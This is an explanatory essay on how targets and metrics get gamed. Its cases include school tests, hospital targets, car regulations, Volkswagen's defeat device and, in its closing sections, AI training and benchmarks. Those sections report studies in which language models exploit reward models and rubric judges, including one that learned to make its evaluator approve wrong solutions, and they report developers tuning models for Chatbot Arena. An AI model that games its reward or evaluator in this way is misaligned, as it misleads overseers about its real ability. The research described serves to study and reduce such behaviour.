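In 2012 YouTube shifted its emphasis from the number of views a video received to the time people spent watching it. Suppose that 1,000 people click on a video with a misleading thumbnail and leave after 10 seconds, while 400 people click on one with an accurate thumbnail and watch for 4 minutes. The misleading video gets more views, but only about 167 minutes of watch time against 1,600 for the other. If the maker of the accurately labelled video then stretches it, so that only 300 people click but each watches for 8 minutes, its total rises to 2,400 minutes. We would therefore expect fewer misleading thumbnails and longer videos.

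The first of these predictions has some indirect support. *Measure What Matters*, a book by the Google investor John Doerr that Partnership on AI cites, says that when YouTube penalised clickbait, people used the site less at first, but use recovered within months as they looked for more satisfying videos. Doerr had a stake in the company's success, and his account concerns viewers, so it doesn't establish whether producers made better videos or YouTube just became better at finding the ones it already had. YouTube also added measures of user satisfaction and social responsibility around 2015, without saying exactly what they were, so later changes in videos can't be credited to watch time alone.

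A fairer test would follow people whose channels were already active in 2011, and compare the length of their videos on YouTube with the length of their videos on sites that didn't change their formula. Faster internet connections also encouraged longer videos in those years, but they would have done so on every site.

### The law school ranking after the boycott

The U.S. News law school ranking is a test case for Espeland and Sauder's claim that one dominant formula had changed how schools chose students and spent money. In November 2022 Yale Law School announced it would stop giving the magazine data, and Harvard did the same that day. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the ranking penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based scholarships. Dozens of other schools joined the boycott over the following months.

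The law schools couldn't leave the ranking, however. The American Bar Association, which accredits them, requires them to publish many of the figures the magazine uses, so U.S. News continued to rank them from public data. In 2023 it introduced a new formula. GSRA (2016), in an article about Espeland and Sauder's later book, gives some of the old formula's weights, including 12.5% for scores on the LSAT, the admission test.

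| Part of the score | Weight in 2016 | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Admission test scores | 12.5% | 5% |
| Undergraduate grades | 10% | 4% |
| Graduates' employment | 18% | 33% |
| Bar examination results | 2% | 25% |
| Spending per student | about 11% | none |
| Everything else | about 6% | 8% |

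The new weights could change how a dean who cared only about rank would spend the same money. Suppose, as an invented example, that $1 million of scholarships for applicants with high test scores raises a school's test results by 0.2 standard deviations, while $1 million spent on its careers office raises employment by 0.1. Multiplying each gain by its weight gives 2.5 for scholarships and 1.8 for careers under the old formula, but 1.0 and 3.3 under the new one. The dean would switch the money from scholarships to the careers office, even if the school's budget and applicants stayed the same. The old formula also gave schools credit for spending more per student, whether or not the money improved anything, and the new one dropped that credit.

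The interviews in Espeland and Sauder's book give reason to expect some practices to outlast the formula. A faculty member at a leading school said the school based admissions almost entirely on the LSAT, which counted for only an eighth of the ranking score. Officials believed that other schools and applicants judged them by their average LSAT score, regardless of the points it earned. Reducing the LSAT's weight doesn't change that belief, and academics who share it will still fill in the reputation survey. If one school cut its merit scholarships while others kept theirs, it would also lose applicants to them, much as Princeton suffered when it tried to stop grade inflation.

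Reporting has tended to respond faster. One careers director told Espeland and Sauder that staff under pressure might ask a graduate to take a job painting nails until the school had submitted its employment figures. The American Bar Association and U.S. News later tightened their rules so that such a job no longer counted as much as one at a law firm. Sauder expected schools to keep finding ways round such rules. The 2023 formula may have created one, because it gives full credit for some long-term jobs that the schools themselves pay for. A fellowship at a legal aid office could be the kind of job Gerken wanted the ranking to stop discouraging or a way to hide unemployment, and it would count the same towards the employment rate either way.

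The first new ranking couldn't show any of these responses because it used test scores from students who had enrolled in 2022 and jobs that earlier graduates had already found. Schools moved up or down because the magazine had weighted existing data differently. Later admissions figures reflect other changes as well as the formula's effect. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, in August 2024 the LSAT lost its logic games section, and applications then rose sharply. Simply comparing admissions before and after the boycott in the public record up to 2026 therefore can't isolate the formula's effect.

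A better comparison would be between schools that the new formula affected differently. Researchers could calculate how many places one more LSAT point would have gained each school under the old weights and under the new ones. If schools had been following the formula, those whose potential gain fell most should have cut their merit scholarships most, even though all schools faced the same court ruling and new test. The American Bar Association's annual figures include test scores and grant sizes, but researchers would also need the schools' own records of why each student received a grant. Because a scholarship usually lasts three years, they should compare offers to new students rather than total spending. If the schools with the least left to gain were still paying as much for high scores several years later, the practice would have outlasted the old formula.

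## Do targets change the activity or only the record? Schools, hospitals and cars

The American Bar Association's figures might show whether law schools had stopped paying for high test scores, but not whether their students learned more law. Several studies of schools, hospitals and car makers have either a second measure that nobody had a reason to raise or a comparison group without the target. These often let us tell whether a figure improved because people altered records, moved effort towards what the target counts, took on different pupils or patients, or redesigned the product.

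### Two tests of the same children

During the 1990s, some American states began to reward and punish schools according to their pupils' scores on a state test. The federal government also tests a sample of children through the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), but schools gain nothing from a high score on it. If children have become better readers, scores should rise on both tests.

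In Kentucky, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose sharply between 1992 and 1994. According to Education Week (2008), the testing researcher Daniel Koretz pointed out that their scores on the national NAEP test slipped slightly over the same period, and he called the state gains "bogus". NAS (2011), a review of test-based incentives published by the US National Academy of Sciences, cites work by Koretz and Sheila Barron showing that Kentucky's NAEP maths scores rose only about a quarter as much as its state scores, and no more than was typical of other states. High-school students also made large gains on the state test that didn't appear in their scores on the ACT, a college admission test.

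Many teachers also doubted the gains. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, asked teachers what had raised their schools' scores. Over half said that familiarity with the test and work with practice materials had contributed a great deal, but only 16% said the same of broad improvements in knowledge and skill.

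Kentucky's later results were better, with NAEP reading scores rising between 1994 and 1998. Critics wondered whether scores rose only because schools had excluded more children with disabilities. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher compared the excluded children with similar ones who had taken the state test, and concluded that the gain was as large as originally reported. Some of the improvement may therefore have been real but delayed. Reading scores also rose nationally in those years, so the state's testing programme can't account for all of the gain.

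*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) made a similar comparison in Texas, where people were calling the rise in state scores a miracle. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading improved by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on their ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The gap between black and white pupils narrowed substantially on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP, where by 1998 it was about twice as large. Some of this difference could have arisen because the state test was too easy for the strongest pupils, who can't improve on a perfect score.

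Fourth-grade maths was an exception. Between 1992 and 1996, Texan children gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, clearly more than children in the rest of the country, although their state scores rose even faster. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts a public quarrel over the study, which came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election and seemed to contradict another team at the same research institute, RAND. That team had compared states after allowing for their pupils' backgrounds, and had praised Texas's NAEP results. Both teams could be right, because Texan children could do well for their circumstances and be improving in maths while the state test greatly exaggerated their progress.

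Klein and his colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Children who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. But schools with high average scores on the state test did hardly any better than other schools on the extra tests, with correlations of −0.07 to 0.21. Schools' averages on the extra tests agreed closely with one another, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. This is what we would expect if some schools drilled their pupils for the state test much more than others did. The schools weren't a representative sample, and with only 20 of them, a true correlation of about 0.4 between schools' averages on the state test and the extra tests could have produced the weak correlations by chance, though one as high as 0.7 is very unlikely to have done so.

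### What a higher score can mean

Scores can rise like this without any cheating. Suppose a maths course has 40 topics and the state test covers 30 of them. A teacher has 120 hours and spends 3 on each topic. The class learns a fifth of a topic per hour, so the children learn 60% of each one. The teacher then moves 20 hours from the untested topics to the tested ones. Each tested topic now gets 3.67 hours and each untested topic gets 1.

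| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the 30 tested topics | 60% | 73% |
| Knowledge of the 10 untested topics | 60% | 20% |
| Knowledge of the whole course | 60% | 60% |

Scores rise by 13 percentage points on the state test but not on a test of the whole course. Nobody has falsified anything, and the children know more about the tested topics. This is the multitask problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, and it changes the activity as well as the record.

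Real teachers also drill pupils in the format of the questions, which may not even improve their grasp of the tested topics. The best evidence comes from a large school district that replaced one standardised test with another. NAS describes how Koretz and his colleagues gave pupils the old test again four years later. Scores on the new test had risen since its introduction, but scores on the old one had fallen. This is close to a changed-objective comparison, because only the test changed, not the district or the subject. Teachers seem to have stopped whatever they had been doing to raise the old scores once those scores no longer mattered.

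### Which children the schools helped

In 1996 Chicago began its own testing programme, under which low-scoring pupils could be made to repeat a grade and low-scoring schools could be put on probation. Brian Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that maths and reading scores on the district's test then rose well above their earlier trend, but that pupils made no comparable gains on a state test with lower stakes. He also found changes in selection as well as effort. Teachers placed more children in special education, made more of them repeat a grade before it was compulsory, and gave less attention to science and social studies.

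Some teachers altered the record directly. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where answer sheets contained suspicious blocks of identical answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. When officials retested some of the suspected classes under supervision, scores fell by more than a year's normal progress. But cheating on this scale can't explain most of the citywide rise, because adding a full year's progress in 5% of classrooms would raise the average by only a twentieth of a year.

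The way officials turn scores into a target also affects which children benefit. If a school is judged on its average score, any child's improvement helps it, but if it's judged on the proportion of children who reach a pass mark, it gains only when a child crosses that mark. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, tested this with the scores of Chicago's fifth-graders before and after the introduction of the city's programme and of the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which counted how many pupils were proficient. According to the NAS review, which divides the ability range into tenths, the largest gains were in the middle, particularly in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom. The top tenth gained little or nothing, and the bottom two tenths didn't improve or got worse.

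This pattern is hard to explain as cheating or as familiarity with the test, which should have helped weak pupils too. It suggests that teachers gave extra help to children who might just pass. NAS also cites two studies in which teachers said they did this, and some worried about the effect on the other pupils.

### A bonus that helped in other subjects

A large trial in India had a very different result from the American studies. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly assigned 500 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh to different groups. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' improvement. In another 100, the teachers shared a bonus based on the whole school's improvement. A further 100 had no bonus, and the remaining 200 received either an extra teacher or a cash grant. The bonus depended on the average gain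 in maths and language, so every child's score counted. An outside organisation ran the tests. According to *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, an earlier draft of the paper, the average bonus was only 3% of annual pay.

In that draft, children in the bonus schools scored 0.19 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.12 higher in language than children in schools without bonuses. By the end of the second year, the gaps were 0.27 and 0.17. The tests included "mechanical" questions in a familiar textbook format and "conceptual" questions that pupils couldn't answer by rote, and children in the bonus schools did better on both. They also scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, although those subjects carried no bonus.

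If teachers had only moved their effort, as in the invented maths course, science and social studies scores should have fallen. Instead the teachers seem to have worked harder overall, or children who had learned to read and count may have found other subjects easier. Teachers in the bonus schools were absent about as often as the others, and observers noticed little difference in their classrooms, but in interviews they reported giving extra lessons, homework and practice tests. Those reports could be exaggerated. The test results are better evidence because the researchers assigned the bonuses at random. According to PDEL's *teacher performance pay*, a summary by a research centre at the University of California, San Diego, the two groups of schools lost pupils at the same rate, so teachers hadn't raised the average by driving out weak pupils.

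The summary also reports that the bonuses were three times as cost-effective as the extra teachers and grants. This doesn't mean bonuses would work as well in Texas. Neth's example of an optimiser that starts with unused resources may apply to the Indian village schools, because they had a lot of unused teaching time.

But poverty and spare capacity can't be the whole explanation. *Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, describes a trial in 100 rural Kenyan schools, half of which offered teachers prizes based on their pupils' results in government exams. Scores rose on those exams but not on other tests without prizes, and the gains didn't last after the programme ended. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions but didn't come to work more often or set more homework. The Kenyan trial also used average scores and penalised schools when pupils missed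 the exam, so its design wasn't obviously worse than the Indian one. Nobody has shown why the two trials turned out so differently.

These studies provide little evidence about teachers' or pupils' aims. NAS cites an experiment by Wendy Grolnick and Richard Ryan in which elementary-school pupils read a passage. Beforehand, some were told that their teacher would receive their test grade, others that the test would carry no consequences, and the rest that there would be no test. The graded pupils learned more by rote in the short term but understood the ideas less well. The experiment used only one reading task, and the review found almost no evidence on how years of test incentives had affected what people do when the incentives don't apply.

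### Waiting for treatment in England

From 2000 the English health service set maximum waiting times, published each hospital's results and threatened to dismiss managers who missed their targets. Critics called this "targets and terror". In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood acknowledge that reported waits improved dramatically, but also give examples of gaming.

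Some gaming affected only the records. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls about life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. Some services recorded a large spike of response times just under 8 minutes and very few just over, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Other gaming affected patients. In the week in 2003 when the government measured waits in emergency departments, hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations. At an eye hospital in Bristol, managers met the target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 people lost some of their sight as a result.

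Bevan and Hood had no way to estimate how much of the improvement was false. They mention one independent measure, a 2004–05 patient survey in which about three-quarters of people said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. The official figure was 96%. Patients may misjudge the time, and may count from when they walked in rather than when a clerk registered them, but the gap is large.

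Scotland had a similar health service but didn't adopt the English regime, so it serves as a comparison. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues compared the proportions of people on each country's waiting list who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months. England's fell relative to Scotland's in both published and unpublished figures, though by different amounts. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Propper and colleagues looked for the harms that Bevan and Hood's examples suggest. They compared English hospitals under more and less pressure from the target, and found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health.

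These findings make it unlikely that English hospitals met the targets mainly by false reporting or by diverting care from other patients. They are still consistent with what happened in Bristol, because a national average can stay the same while one hospital harms its patients, and none of the hospital statistics in these studies counted people waiting for an eye appointment.

The strongest evidence comes from the rule that patients must leave an emergency department within four hours. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found far more recorded departures just before the limit than the smooth pattern of other waits would predict. They used that pattern to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target, and found that it had shortened affected patients' visits by about 19 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted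 more people to the wards, sometimes probably just to meet the limit. But deaths among affected patients fell by about 14%, and it's much harder for a hospital to misreport a death than a departure time. The researchers think that shorter waits saved more lives than the extra admissions did. Their estimates depend on how closely waits would have followed the smooth pattern without the target, so the size of the effects is less certain than their direction.

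### Did readmission penalties cost lives?

In 2010 the US Congress decided to penalise hospitals if too many older patients came back within 30 days of leaving. The penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A readmission can mean that the hospital sent somebody home too early or that a sick person got the care they needed. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2016) reports that readmission rates for the three conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while rates for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%.

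A change in paperwork exaggerated the programme's apparent success. Officials compare a hospital's readmissions with the number they would expect given how ill its patients are. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 patients return, as officials expected. If the hospital starts to record more of its patients' illnesses, officials might expect 22, and the hospital would seem to have improved by 9% even though the same 20 people came back. In *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) point out that shortly after Congress passed the law, a new electronic form let hospitals list many more diagnoses per patient. Allowing for this removed about half of the apparent decline in risk-adjusted readmissions for the three conditions. The new form could have changed the records without hospitals trying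 to game the penalty.

The dispute over deaths became serious when Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018), in a study of about 8 million hospital stays, found that more patients were dying within 30 days of discharge. For heart failure, deaths were already rising before the programme, and the rise was about 0.25 percentage points larger after the penalties began. For pneumonia, it was 0.40 points larger. There was no such increase after heart attacks. Most of the extra deaths were among people who hadn't been readmitted, as we'd expect if hospitals had turned away patients who needed hospital care.

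But when the same researchers counted all deaths within 45 days of *admission*, they found no significant increase for any of the three conditions. Some patients may therefore have died at home instead of in hospital, for instance because more dying people went into hospice care. Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) found no sudden change in monthly mortality trends when Congress announced the programme or when the penalties started. Doctors were also treating more of the milder cases outside hospital, so the patients they admitted were probably sicker in ways the records didn't fully show.

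Both of these studies mainly compare mortality before and after the programme. Atul Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) instead compares hospitals with stronger and weaker reasons to expect a penalty. He concluded that the penalties reduced readmissions, partly because hospitals gave better care and partly because they became less willing to readmit returning patients. He also found lower mortality among heart attack patients, but that doesn't settle the argument about heart failure and pneumonia. On present evidence, the penalties changed how hospitals treated people, but it is unproven that they raised overall mortality.

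### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan sets fuel-economy standards that depend on a car's weight. Heavy cars use more fuel, so their requirement is lower, and it falls in steps. Under the schedule for 2010, a petrol car weighing between 1,016 and 1,265 kg had to travel 16 km per litre. From 1,266 kg, the requirement was 13 km per litre. The maker of a 1,250 kg car that travelled 14 km per litre could redesign the engine, or could add 16 kg and meet the standard immediately.

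In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and James Sallee studied the weights of new cars sold in Japan between 2001 and 2013. A graph of the number of models at each weight has tall spikes just above the thresholds and gaps just below them. It would be fairly smooth if makers had ignored the steps. To estimate what makers would have built without the steps, Ito and Sallee fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the graph away from the thresholds, then counted the models above it. They concluded that makers had made about 10% of cars heavier, by about 110 kg on average.

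When Japan later brought in a new schedule with different thresholds, the spikes moved to the new ones. That is hard to explain by another cause, such as a popular chassis size. This is one of the clearest changed-objective comparisons in any industry. It is also a clear case of manufacturers changing the cars themselves, because an inspector who weighed every car would have found the declared weights accurate.

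The extra weight worked against the standard's purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to people in other vehicles. Ito and Sallee estimate that the added danger costs roughly $1 billion a year, though this figure relies on other researchers' estimates of how many deaths extra weight causes. A single requirement for all cars would remove the reason to add weight, but it would be very expensive for firms that make large cars, while makers of small cars could meet it with almost no effort.

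### A false reading on the road

Volkswagen improved its cars' emissions test results without reducing their pollution on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software that detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

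The second measure in this case came from portable instruments. Researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars with the instruments on board and published their results in 2014. Two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the American limit. A BMW mostly stayed within it, so the test conditions did not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

Japanese car makers and Volkswagen both met a standard without serving its purpose, but better measurement would have helped only with Volkswagen. Measuring emissions on the road exposes Volkswagen's software. More accurate scales would do nothing about the heavier Japanese cars, because the problem was the rule itself.

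A false reading can still have real consequences when people trust it. Volkswagen's fraud changed only the reading for each car, but it affected which cars were on the road, because regulators allowed the cars to be sold and some buyers chose them because they seemed clean. *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* (Diane Alexander and Hannes Schwandt, 2022) uses the uneven spread of these cars across the United States to estimate the harm. Where they raised exhaust pollution by 10%, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9% and the rate of acute asthma attacks among children rose by 8%.

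### When the payments stop

From 2004, British general practices earned part of their income from their performance on many quality indicators, such as the proportion of heart patients whose cholesterol was under control. In 2014 the English health service stopped paying for some of these indicators but not others.

Mark Minchin and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, examined the electronic records of 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. They followed 12 indicators that no longer earned practices payments and 6 that still did. In the first year after the payments ended, recorded performance fell on all 12 and barely changed on the other 6.

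| Indicator that lost its payment | Fall in the first year |
|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | 62.3 percentage points |
| Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid | 12.1 percentage points |
| Cholesterol under control in patients with heart disease | 10.7 percentage points |

The falls differ so much partly because the information enters the record in different ways. A doctor has to enter lifestyle advice by hand. When the payment stops, some doctors will stop giving the advice, but others will keep giving it and stop recording it. The records look the same in both cases. Laboratories send results to the practice's computer automatically, so a drop in thyroid tests is much more likely to mean that doctors ordered fewer of them.

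Even that doesn't necessarily mean care got worse. Some patients with stable thyroid disease may have been having more tests than they needed. The cholesterol figure is also ambiguous, because a patient counts as under control only if a recent test shows it. Suppose a doctor tests all 100 patients and 80 have healthy cholesterol. If the doctor later tests only 85 of the 100, chosen at random, the records will show about 68 under control, a fall of 12 points, although nobody's cholesterol has changed. To find out whether patients were harmed, researchers would need a measure such as the number of heart attacks, which takes years to change and has many other causes.

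If much of the fall was a change in recording, much of the rise when the payments began may have been too.

Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016, while England kept most of it. Daniel Morales and colleagues (2023), in the *BMJ*, used England as the comparison group and found that Scotland's recorded performance was lower on 10 of 16 indicators three years later. The largest differences were again in activities that staff had to document, such as care plans for patients with serious mental illness, but recorded blood pressure control was also worse. Flu vaccination didn't change significantly. Vaccinations are less likely than advice to go unrecorded, so this suggests that practices kept up at least some of their work without the money.

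### Why some targets help and others harm

In Texas, the same test put two kinds of pressure on schools. David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed high-school students of the 1990s to age 25. At schools in danger of the lowest rating, students got better test scores, were later more likely to finish a four-year degree, and earned about 1% more. At schools that could hope for one of the higher ratings, students gained nothing on average, and those with low scores ended up with less education and lower earnings. These schools had classified more of their weak students as having special needs, which kept those students' scores out of the rating.

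These findings qualify the comparison with NAEP, because some Texas schools that worked hard to raise scores also improved their students' lives. Inflated scores therefore don't prove that children learned nothing of value. The findings also suggest that the harm depended on what a school could easily do. A failing school with many weak students couldn't exempt them all, so it had to teach them, but a school just short of a good rating could get there by removing a few students from the count.

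The other cases mostly fit this explanation. An emergency department can't exempt a patient who has already arrived, and treating people sooner is one of the main ways to meet a four-hour limit. In Bristol, the easiest way to see new patients was to cancel appointments that nobody counted. Japanese makers could add a little weight more cheaply than they could improve an engine. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of scoring rules, people improve what a score is meant to measure when no easier activity raises the score as much.

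Pass marks and steps make the easiest ways to meet a target more attractive, because a few points or kilograms near a threshold can bring the whole reward, while an improvement far from it brings nothing. The Indian bonus had no pass mark for individual children, and the researchers found gains across a wide range of pupils. Independent examiners also help, but only against altered records. They would have stopped the Chicago teachers who changed answer sheets, but not those who concentrated on children near the pass mark.

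None of these studies randomly assigned the features that seem to matter, such as exemptions or thresholds, and the Kenyan trial is a reason not to assume that those features will always have the same effect. A target's effects on people can last longer than the practices it encouraged. Car makers moved their weights to new thresholds within a few years, and teachers soon stopped preparing children for a test that no longer counted. But a heavy car stays on the road for a decade or more, and the Texan students whose schools had removed them from the count were still earning less at 25.

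## Do AI training objectives and benchmarks change the world they measure?

Volkswagen's cars did well on emissions tests without being clean, while Japanese makers built heavier cars because of how a standard was written. AI developers can respond to a metric in either way. A model's score can rise without the model getting better at the task, or a developer can build a different model or choose different research because of what a benchmark rewards. People who use a model may also come to think, write or behave differently because of the objective its developers gave it, but researchers know much less about these effects than about scores.

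### When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model learns from people's actual choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward is an imperfect proxy for human judgement. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

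Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a developer optimises a language model harder against a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, optimised a language model against these smaller models, and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising.

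One way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. For this method, the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distance d measures how far the chosen answers depart from the model's usual ones. α represents how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its errors catch up. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gains are:

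| Answers to choose from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted their results for up to 60,000. Independent, normally distributed noise would only have slowed the rise, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model. The fall was therefore caused either by another sort of noise or by one of Manheim and Garrabrant's other kinds of proxy failure.

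More human choices make a reward model harder to over-optimise, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point (d² in the earlier formula), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller limit applies. If a developer has few comparisons, letting the model move further can't raise that limit, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by a factor of only about 1.4. The best gold scores in their experiments grew roughly as the formula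 predicts, although these also used a gold model instead of people.

### Judges with checklists

For tasks without a single right answer, such as medical advice, many developers now use an AI judge that marks each answer against a checklist, or rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge mark its answers to a separate set of questions. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Strictness would have lowered the stronger judge's scores throughout, so it can't explain why they fell as the weaker judge's rose. A model can learn, for instance, to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies a criterion such as "well-organized"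 whatever the content.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing the same model under different training objectives. The researchers kept the model and settings the same and changed only the judge that graded its answers. At each stage, they took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and measured the share of those credits that a panel of three leading AI models unanimously rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The weak judge's most common mistake was to give full credit to an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement.

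A better judge didn't make up for a poor rubric. After training with the strong judge, the model's new answers did better than its original ones when judges used the rubric, but judges who ignored it preferred the originals. The new answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The objective had therefore changed how the model wrote as well as inflating its score.

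Several remedies delay the decline. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. In science, the stronger judge's score then ended near 53% instead of 46%, still well below its peak. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model also helped, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), adding penalties to the reward kept a model's counselling and creative writing improving for longer.

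The most encouraging result comes from reasoning problems with known answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator approve wrong solutions. Late in training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Supplying the right answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The experiment is also unusually clear evidence that reward can diverge from ability, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

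Most of the other studies use a stronger AI judge, though people would be better because two AI judges may share tastes that people don't. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which makes this less of a worry. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people compared a reward-trained model with the original. The majority favoured the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The test was small and the raters weren't experts, so they could have missed errors that a doctor would notice. But the result isn't surprising, because Gao and colleagues' curve also rises before it falls.

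### Building a model for the leaderboard

For several years the most influential ranking of chatbots was Chatbot Arena, now run by the company LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each chatbot i has a strength πᵢ and beats chatbot j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

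*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

A company that publishes the highest of several scores tends to publish a lucky one, but the size of this effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two figures from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it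 to vanish as new votes come in. When Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. A gap that size is ordinary chance variation, although four other models fell between the two scores.

LMArena also argues that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. This is a fair defence of the scores, but it implies that the ranking influences which model a company releases. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another Cohere model. Both had done well in internal tests, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059. A company that cared only about its rank would release the higher-scoring version, even if the other was better at something that Arena visitors seldom ask about. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which LMArena says that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model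 to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that the public could download. Meta had built a different model for the metric, which is clearer evidence of a real change than any dispute over points. In a later post, Willison complained that LMArena's reply to the paper had ignored the incentive to do this.

Singh and colleagues also tested what a company could gain by training on the Arena's own data. They trained the same base model three times for the same number of steps, and varied only how much of the data came from the Arena:

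| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate is against one of Meta's models, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The gain on Arena-style prompts is large, but LMArena points out that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the winners on a fixed set of 500 prompts. The flat MMLU scores don't prove that the gain was meaningless, because a model could become much better at answering the questions people ask without gaining academic knowledge. The experiment does show that optimising for the Arena produces a different model, and that its improvement doesn't carry over to everything else.

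### The decline of SWE-bench

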